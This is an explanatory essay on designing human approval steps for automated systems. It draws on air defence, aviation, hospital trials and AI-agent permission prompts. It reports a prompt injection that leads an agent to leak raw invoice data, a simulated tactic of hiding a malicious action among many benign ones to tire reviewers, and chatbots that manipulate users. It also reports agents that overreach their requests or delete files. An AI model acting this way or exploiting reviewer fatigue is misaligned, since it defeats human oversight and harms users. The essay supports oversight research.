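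In the experiment's busier sessions, the worst scores came at the level that Cummings and Mitchell consider closest to consent. This looks like evidence against consent, but at that level the computer only recommended changes to the schedule. It highlighted periods when the operator would be overloaded, and operators responded by asking for more and more delays, which added to their work.

The highlighting made every predicted overload look equally certain, although predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Under pressure, operators treated them all alike. This result is little evidence about asking for permission, but it supports the first screen of the airspace interface, because people who had a recommendation with no indication of its uncertainty did worse than people with a plain table.

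Operators still have to pay attention when they manage by exception. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell estimated how many drones one person can supervise, accounting for the time drones spend waiting for a decision. Even in a highly automated exception system, the delays caused when operators lost track of the situation reduced capacity by 36%. If a model without delays predicts that someone can supervise ten drones, the real number would be about six.

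### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft had not answered an electronic identification request. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They launched because they believed a missile was heading towards them.

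On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander had only told the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The F/A-18 case, as Scharre tells it, shows the danger of management by exception, because the missile launched without anyone deciding to fire it. But the operators who shot down the Tornado did decide to fire. They saw a wrong label, had nothing on their screens to contradict it, and believed that waiting could kill them.

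In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, just as the flock of birds near the base made the "drone" labels unreliable without any sensor failing.

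The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between Patriot batteries and other sensors. These additions matter because an approval button would have done little for the Tornado unless the Patriot crew also had a way to find out that the aircraft's label was wrong.

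### What an operator needs in order to refuse

An operator can refuse a bad action only if the approval screen shows its consequences. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight computer. The computer had a different beacon stored under "R", about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The pilots approved this destination without recognising that the aircraft would turn to reach it. The aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending among mountains. Olson recounts that the crew took almost a minute to realise this, and the aircraft hit the terrain.

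Hahn and Hansman's drawings suggest a way to help the operator. At the air base, the approval screen could show the predicted path of the track, the area where debris would fall and any friendly equipment that a jammer would affect, instead of showing only "Authorise 'drone'?" and leaving the operator to imagine the rest.

Operators also need to predict what the system will do so that they notice when it proposes something else. Training can build these expectations, but the professional 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's study still missed the automation's extra actions. It therefore seems safer for the screen to highlight anything the system will do beyond what the operator asked for.

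Some proposals are too complicated for an operator to check. Olson mentions a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes failed to account for where a storm was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They had the authority to refuse, but checking whether a route was safe would have meant redoing the computer's calculations.

Finally, the operator needs enough time and a practical way to refuse. In a survey of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, while far fewer involved taking manual control. Pilots who knew the computer was wrong didn't necessarily know how to correct it. If rejecting a "drone" label leaves the operator with an unexplained object approaching the base, "Authorise" may seem like the easier choice. A "Hold" option and a direct line to the lookout make refusing much easier.

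### When waiting does the harm

Whether there is time to ask for an operator's consent depends on how far away the threat appears, how fast it flies and how long the crew needs to respond. Suppose the crew needs 60 seconds to respond to an alert. A drone that appears 3 kilometres away and flies at 12.5 metres per second arrives in four minutes, which leaves the operator three minutes to decide. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 700 metres per second arrives in less than 30 seconds, so the crew could not respond in time even if the operator consented immediately. Only an automatic defence could, and the most the operator could do is stop it.

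The same reasoning applies outside war. Olson points out that pilots can't take over a landing in near-zero visibility because it requires more precision than humans are capable of. When two aircraft are about to collide, a few seconds of hesitation could do more harm than an occasional unnecessary manoeuvre. Where a wrong action does little damage, constant requests for approval may not be worth the operator's attention. After their experiment with armed drones, Cummings and Mitchell suggested that management by exception may suit reconnaissance flights but may not be feasible for releasing weapons.

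Management by exception has its own timing problem. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied it by having controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through a future system in which aircraft choose their own paths and controllers step in only when necessary. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have no time left to fix the problem. A countdown on an airspace screen creates the same dilemma, because an operator who is unsure about a track must either stop the system on a hunch or let it fire.

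Letting the system act by exception against missiles, while requiring consent for everything slower, could exempt the worst mistakes from approval. This compromise would give the operator a say wherever there is time for one, but the system's own label would determine which rule applied. In 2003 it labelled both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles.

The base could add a condition that the system may act alone only while its sensors are working properly, and must ask for consent as soon as the radar is jammed or the camera fogs up. This would helpfully require approval when labels are least reliable. But it would also give an attacker a reason to jam the radar, since waiting for consent would slow the defence just before the missile arrives.

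## Which approval steps make people check, and what do they cost?

If the air base requires consent, someone has to decide what an operator must do to give it. A click takes almost no time, while more demanding steps take seconds the operator may not have. Those steps don't always make people think more, because people can complete most of them without examining the label.

The table lists six approval steps, roughly from the least to the most demanding.

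| Approval step | What the operator should do | How to complete it without thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Click "Authorise" | Decide whether the label is right | Press the button |
| Wait until the button becomes active | Use the delay to look at the evidence | Do something else for ten seconds |
| Re-enter a key fact | Find the fact and compare it with the request | Copy it from the same screen |
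| Acknowledge each named fault | Read every notice and consider its effect | Tick all the boxes from top to bottom |
| State a reason | Put the evidence into words | Type "looks like a drone" every time |
| Decide before the AI's answer appears | Judge the object independently | Guess, then switch to the AI's answer |

Acknowledging each fault is the step most like the airspace interface's notices, but there seems to be no good trial of it. There is better evidence for the other steps, much of it from hospitals.

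### Retyping a patient's identity

Doctors sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a clinician who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the baby's record for his mother's, and a man who lost a healthy kidney because he shared a name with another patient.

Jason Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders*, compared two ways to prevent staff from entering orders for the wrong patient. (He is not the Adelman of the Patriot experiments.) They randomly divided 4,028 hospital staff who enter orders into three groups. One group confirmed the patient's identity with a single click, another retyped the patient's initials, sex and age, and the third did neither. The click reduced the odds of a suspected wrong-patient order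 by 16%, and retyping by 40%. The click took about half a second, and retyping 6.6 seconds.

The researchers counted an order as suspect if someone cancelled it within minutes and then placed it for a different patient. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes this "retract-and-reorder" method as one of the main automated ways to find wrong-patient orders. When Adelman's team checked a sample of suspect orders, about three quarters had been for the wrong patient. But the method finds only mistakes that people quickly notice themselves, so the trial can't show whether retyping also prevents the mistakes that nobody notices, which are more dangerous.

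Because wrong-patient orders are rare, staff spend the extra seconds on many sessions for each error they prevent. Suppose one ordering session in 1,000 is for the wrong patient. Over 1,000 sessions, the click takes 8 minutes and prevents 0.16 errors, or one error for every 52 minutes of staff time. Retyping takes 110 minutes and prevents 0.4 errors, or one for every 4.6 hours. The click takes less time per error prevented, but it doesn't prevent most of the errors. If some of those errors could kill a patient, spending 4.6 hours to prevent one is still reasonable.

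Retyping probably works because people have to look up a fact that differs between the right patient and the wrong one. An operator at the air base who retypes a track number confirms that it is the intended track, but this can't reveal a wrong label, because drones and birds both have track numbers.

A picture may have a similar effect without adding a step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Staff placed significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, and the photographs added no time. The study wasn't randomised, so patients with photographs may have differed from the others in ways that also made mistakes less likely. The air base could similarly show the latest camera image beside the word "Drone". This would be easy to try, but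 the image wouldn't help if the lens was fogged.

### A block that delayed treatment

A system can also block an action almost completely. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, a trial of 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The block applied to orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding.

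Clinicians didn't order the drug again within ten minutes after 111 of 194 blocked orders (57%), compared with 20 of 148 orders (13.5%) in the control group. The block changed behaviour far more than most warnings do. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately got it late.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the block. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more, with one harmful delay for every 21 of them. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of those 85 orders would have caused a serious bleed, which a count of orders doesn't show.

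The block also removed the option of giving both drugs to any patient, including those who needed both, without making anyone think harder about a particular patient. At the air base, a rule against authorising a "drone" label while the radar is jammed would have the same weakness, because it would delay the response to every drone as well as sparing every bird that morning.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

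Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections that antibiotics can't cure. Meeker and colleagues tested several ways to reduce this with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). One was to ask clinicians to justify such prescriptions in writing, and their answer then appeared in the patient's record. If they wrote nothing, the record showed that they had given no justification.

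In practices where doctors had to justify their prescriptions, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of these visits over 18 months. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, perhaps partly because everyone knew about the study. The justification requirement therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point drop.

That is still a large effect for one text box, but there are two possible explanations. Writing a reason may have made doctors realise that they didn't have one. Or they may have chosen not to prescribe to avoid the typing, or the embarrassment of a colleague reading a weak excuse. Which explanation is right hardly matters in this trial, because the antibiotics were unnecessary either way, but it matters a great deal at the air base, where most "drone" labels are right even in fog. If only "Authorise" requires a written reason, a tired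 operator can avoid the work by rejecting the label on a real drone.

Requiring people to write a response that nobody else will read may add little to a warning. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that warns people when a chatbot tries to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot designed to manipulate them in these ways. Without the tool, they followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With a warning at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7%, a significant drop (p = .004). When the same warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure.

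There was no sign that writing helped, but 30 people per group is too few to establish that it made the warning less effective. The warning worked even though people seldom recognised the manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged it. Judging the tool by how many people reported a problem would therefore have missed its effect.

### Waiting and deciding first

Cognitive forcing makes people reason before they can accept an answer, for example by making them wait for it or decide before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment, in which 199 people chose replacement ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for the suggestion, some had to choose an ingredient before they saw it, and some saw it only if they asked.

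Taken together, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also gave more help to people with a high "need for cognition" (a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), so the people who most need to be slowed down may benefit least.

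Computer security research also gives some support for making people wait. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which warning dialogs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. They also cite a brain-imaging study by Jenkins and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to disregard a message that interrupts another task, and that showing it at a quieter moment greatly reduces this. If the airspace interface starts a ten-second wait while the operator is busy with another track, the operator will probably spend the wait on that other track.

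Cognitive forcing has failed in medicine more than once. A controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014) found that cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce biases in diagnosis. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites this trial in its discussion of anchoring among ophthalmologists. The trial taught people to question their own reasoning, though, and an interface that makes them do it might work better.

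But Vejandla and colleagues (2026) also found no benefit when they tested forcing in AI-assisted decisions. In their trial, 373 participants judged whether people in a psychiatric emergency were likely to become violent. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

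One possible reason is that forcing people to think gives them no new information. Someone who replaces the ingredients in a meal can work out which one has the most carbohydrates by looking at the picture again. But a short description of a person in crisis may not contain anything that settles whether they will turn violent, however long someone thinks about it. The same was true of the foggy picture in an earlier example, where an operator who rightly doubted the system still decided no better.

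Changing what the AI outputs may work better than adding an approval step afterwards. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the men in the summaries. Participants' decisions became biased when a biased AI recommended an action, but stayed unbiased when the AI only flagged a risk of violence. This fits with the icing experiments, in which wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong descriptions did.

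In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record their own estimate before they see the AI's, but warn that a mistaken first estimate can anchor their later judgment. They haven't tested the proposal with working accountants. The X-ray experiment is consistent with this warning, since veterinary radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis almost never changed it after seeing the AI's output.

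A gentler method is for the AI to leave part of the reasoning to the person. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution, but some got only a partial explanation of it. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. In both tasks, people could check the answer themselves, which again may be what makes forcing worthwhile.

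### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now show the user a plan before carrying out a task, and the user approves it much as an operator approves a label. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find its mistakes. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as a summary of product reviews. The researchers put a wrong step in one plan, left a step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third.

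One group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Neither question had a right answer, so participants could continue by choosing any option.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions brought no significant improvement over the click either. Mental workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

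An adjusted analysis in the same paper conflicts with the raw data on two points. In the adjusted analysis, the question about assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with a plain click (an odds ratio of 0.45), although this group had the highest accuracy in the raw data. People also did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw result. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the question about assumptions did produce more accurate feedback than a click, but that needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

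Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it had the worst results, so users' opinions are a poor basis for choosing between approval steps. The question about assumptions probably works better because it points to where a plan goes wrong. An operator at the air base could ask what the label "drone" assumes, for instance that the object is still where the radar last measured it.

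### Showing what an approval will bring about

The steps so far require more from the person. Another approach improves the screen but keeps the ordinary approve and deny buttons. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* for AI agents that ask permission before they send files or change who can see them.

In their example, a user tells an agent to check some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the request breaks the user's rule. The pilot in the cockpit example had the same problem when he or she approved a runway change that also cleared the altitude restrictions.

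Hossain and colleagues' screen shows the user's original rule word for word and the exact action that will follow. It also gives the combined effect in a single statement, which is that the file came from raw invoice data and will go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the rule, so the reviewer still has to judge that.

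The study compared four screens by testing each with 20 volunteers. Each of the 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
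| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, though the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the facts screen (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The consequence screen did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 out of 30 with either screen.

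Hossain and colleagues caution that they did not register their analysis in advance, that their volunteers weren't professional reviewers, and that half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would see. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias that the screen is meant to prevent, and they want an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

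Whether the consequence screen is worth using depends heavily on the share of requests that are unsafe. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people otherwise behaved as they did in the experiment, the screen would prevent about 3 more unsafe approvals than the short description would. It would also add almost 5 hours of reviewing and lead people to refuse about 58 more safe requests, or 19 for each unsafe approval prevented. On those figures, it would make sense to use the screen only for requests that are unusual or hard to undo.

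Some requests don't need a person to review them. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor behind their screen as an automatic gate, which blocked any action that it classified as breaking the rule or couldn't assess. In 120 attacks on one AI agent, the number of unsafe actions that went through fell from 52 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. When the monitor had incomplete records, though, blocking everything it couldn't assess reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. Automatic blocking therefore stops few harmless tasks when the data are good but more when data are missing, as they are on the mornings the airspace interface is meant for.

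### When rejecting takes more work than approving

In many interfaces, a person can approve an AI output with one click but has to do something more to reject it, such as enter the right answer or fill in a form. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to change a wrong label when they also had to supply the correction. People who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors.

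Designers don't always notice the extra work. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), medical experts marked and labelled terms in clinical notes, some of them with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was right, they chose the label in a median of 5 seconds, compared with 7 without a suggestion. When the suggested label was wrong, they took 5 seconds longer than people who had no suggestion. The user with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels was one of the slowest, taking almost twice the median time.

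An operator with a queue of tracks who saves a few seconds with every "Authorise" will therefore feel pressure to agree all day, even if nobody intended it. *Bias in the Loop* recommends that the amount of work not depend on which label the AI suggests. At the air base, that means "Authorise", "Reject" and "Hold" should take the same number of presses. If the base wants a reason, it should ask for one for all three.

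Making approval harder than rejection, as Strom's block and Meeker's text box did, is reasonable when almost every approval is a mistake, as with antibiotics for a cold. With drone labels, it would lead people to reject carelessly instead of approving carelessly.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The effort of checking may also explain why pilots often accepted the flight-planning aid's risky routes.

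No approval step covers what the AI fails to flag. The medical experts with suggestions were less thorough in finding terms that the system had not suggested. Everyone who worked without suggestions marked one patient's blood clot in the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. In the exit survey, the people with suggestions believed they had been more thorough. Similarly, an approval step for "drone" labels would not cover the 40 drones that the airspace system labels "bird" on a foggy morning, and a better "Authorise" button might even draw attention away from them.

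### One approval step for the air base

These findings suggest an approval step for tracks with an active fault notice. The final screen shows the label, the latest camera image and its age, the radar trace, the track's path over the last minute, and the effects of authorisation, such as where debris would fall. The operator taps the piece of evidence that best supports the decision, or "None of these", and then presses "Authorise", "Reject" or "Hold". Every choice takes two taps. Pressing "Hold" automatically sends the lookout a request to identify the object.

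The tap is based on an idea from the trial of patient identities, because the operator has to find something that distinguishes a drone from a bird. An operator could still tap the camera image every time without looking at it, but a log of the taps would at least show which evidence the operator gave as the basis for each decision.

Nobody has tested this step, so its cost can only be a rough guess. Hossain and colleagues' experiment offers some figures to borrow, since about as large a share of "drone" labels are wrong in fog (43%) as requests were unsafe in their study (50%). Suppose that operators approve wrong and right labels at the rates in their table, with the short description standing in for a plain "Authorise" prompt and the consequence screen for the new step. For the 280 "drone" labels on the foggy morning, that gives:

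| | Plain prompt | Evidence step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds authorised as drones, out of 120 | 66 | 29 |
| Real drones held or rejected, out of 160 | 13 | 23 |
| Time per decision | 16 s | 33 s |
| Total operator time | 76 min | 155 min |

The evidence step adds 17 seconds to each decision. With it, the crew fires at 37 fewer birds but wrongly delays about ten more drones, so it is worth using if delaying a drone does less than about four times as much harm as firing at a bird. In clear air, where the labels include 190 drones and 16 birds, the same rates would spare only 5 birds and delay 11 drones. The plain prompt is probably better there, unless firing at a bird does more than twice as much harm as delaying a drone.

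When a decision is delayed, whether the drone gets through depends on how far away it first appears. In the earlier example, a drone that appeared 3 kilometres away left the operator three minutes, enough for a 33-second decision and a one-minute call to the lookout. If a drone at the same speed appears closer than about 1.9 kilometres, the operator can't hold the track while checking with the lookout and still leave the crew a minute to respond.

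Several drones at once are a bigger problem. If ten appear together at 3 kilometres, one operator can deal with all ten in three minutes using the plain prompt, but only five using the evidence step. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) found that time pressure changes how people use different kinds of AI help, so a step that works well in quiet periods may not be the right one during an attack. The interface could fall back to the plain prompt when more than five tracks are waiting, or pass some of them to a second operator.

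Strom's trial is also a reason to let operators bypass the step. An "Authorise now" button could skip the evidence and let the operator add the reason afterwards, where the rest of the shift can read it. The base would have to monitor how often people use the button, because an operator who presses it for every track is again approving with a single click.

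## Why does approval become routine, and what slows that down?

An operator who studies the evidence behind every "drone" label in the first week may press "Authorise now" on every track by the third month. People start approving routinely for four reasons that have little to do with laziness, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

Habituation, the fading of attention to a repeated prompt, can set in even when people have plenty of time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days.

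When errors are rare, people expect to find fewer of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They stopped looking sooner when tools were rare, even though the tools were no harder to see.

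Having too many requests for the time available affects even a reviewer whose attention never slips. Pressure to keep work moving is a separate problem, because a reviewer with enough time and attention may still have a deadline or a commander who wants the queue cleared.

These causes reinforce each other. Suppose one request in 100 is wrong and a proper review takes three minutes. A careful reviewer finds one error every five hours and delays 99 harmless requests. A colleague who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time and has a shorter queue, so a supervisor in a hurry may well prefer the colleague. Each unread approval that turns out fine also makes the next one easier.

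### More requests than minutes

If a proper review takes three minutes, one person can do at most 160 in an eight-hour shift, and only without breaks or tiredness. If 300 requests arrive and the reviewer approves them all, the log will show 300 human approvals, even though at least 140 didn't get a proper review. Dividing the shift equally would leave 96 seconds for each request.

On the foggy morning at the air base, the system flagged 280 tracks as drones. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take one operator 14 hours. At 33 seconds each, which is a guess at how long the evidence step takes, it would take about two and a half hours. So whether an operator can keep up depends heavily on what counts as a proper review.

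The number of outputs to review can be much larger in war. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage. People still validate the targets, but the piece raises the question of when that validation stops being real. If each review took three minutes, 12,000 would take 600 hours, which is a full-time job for about 15 people working 40 hours a week. An army could probably find 15 people, so rubber-stamping isn't inevitable at this volume. But targets don't arrive evenly, and a team big enough for an average week will fall behind during an offensive.

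The sum also counts the 160th review the same as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches a dangerous action 60% of the time at a load of 45 reviews and 20% at a load of 65 or more.

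Turan applied this to 125 actions that AI agents might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% got through when it sent only the riskiest 64%. More review therefore made the simulated system less safe. As Turan says, this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and the simulation contains no human data.

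The same model suggests that an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of the harmless actions for review, the reviewer tires and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The reviewer stays fresh enough to catch the malicious action when the system sends only 26% of them. An enemy could try something similar at the air base with cheap decoys.

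### Doctors and nurses

Hospitals have much longer experience with prompts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers assessed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate and the rest inappropriate.

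It is less clear that clinicians get used to alerts over time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that acceptance of reminders dropped by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and also dropped as more of the reminders were repeats. But responses to a newly introduced alert showed no decline over time. The number of alerts and their repetition seem to have mattered more in this study than months of exposure.

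Requiring a second person to check doesn't solve the problem either. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital, where policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses.

The nurses mostly followed the double-checking policy, but only 36 of the required checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose. Where policy required a double-check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

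This was an observational study, and nurses may have volunteered for extra checks when they had more time, which could itself have reduced errors. Nearly every required check took place in some form, so there were also few unchecked doses for comparison. Still, the difference between required and voluntary checks makes sense, since a nurse who asks for a check probably has a doubt to resolve. A second signature on a "drone" label would have the same problem if the first operator hands over the track saying "looks like a drone".

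### When an AI agent asks for permission

The richest recent evidence comes from AI agents that ask permission before they act, such as Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Most of the commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more informative. Users evidently don't approve everything they are shown, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

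To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That drop looks like habituation, though the testers who clicked fastest would also have seen the most prompts. The early figure is more worrying, because about 83% approved the dangerous command before the session could have worn them down much. They may have brought the habit from other software, or cared little about code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic filter as a replacement for these prompts.

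In a smaller experiment with no product to promote, participants showed better judgement but still gave many approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan registered the main comparisons in advance.

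The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, or 40.3%. They approved 88% of the unrequested calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport calls, they approved 32% of the overreaching actions.

Fatigue can't explain much of this, because the participants answered only 18 prompts and spent about eight seconds on each. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since a traveller might be glad the assistant checked the flight. So the 40% seems to measure how readily people accept a plausible extra, even when they aren't tired.

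Accounts from people who work with agents give some evidence of how months of use affect approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people rarely like to admit to carelessness.

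Interviewees described several of the causes of approval becoming routine. One said of the volume, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours, and only tested the result before shipping it.

Some users turn off approval prompts. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people give it more autonomy as they gain experience. This could reflect earned trust as well as fatigue. Salerno and colleagues make a similar point about repeated approvals, and warn designers not to treat them as a sign of what the user really wants.

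*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. A few involved both.

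Paying more attention would not have helped many of the users who saw uninformative prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. People who see prompts like this also learn that reading them is pointless.

The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file one when an approval prompt works. They do show that a safeguard can get in people's way enough that they turn it off. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

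### How much of this applies to trained operators?

The percentages probably don't apply to air-defence operators, who have training, answer to a commander, and know that a wrong decision may kill someone. Yan's participants faced no real consequences, and Anthropic's testers were working on someone else's test code.

But nurses who give medicine to children also have training and a lot at stake, and their required double-checks still became a formality. Training doesn't give people more time in a shift, so the capacity calculation applies to experts and beginners alike. The pressure to work quickly may be stronger in war. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

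How often the labels are wrong depends on the conditions. In fog with jamming, 43% of the "drone" labels are wrong, so an operator who checks them finds mistakes often and has good reason to keep checking. In clear air, only 8% are wrong, and operators may get used to approving labels without checking them, then continue to do so when fog and jamming make errors more common.

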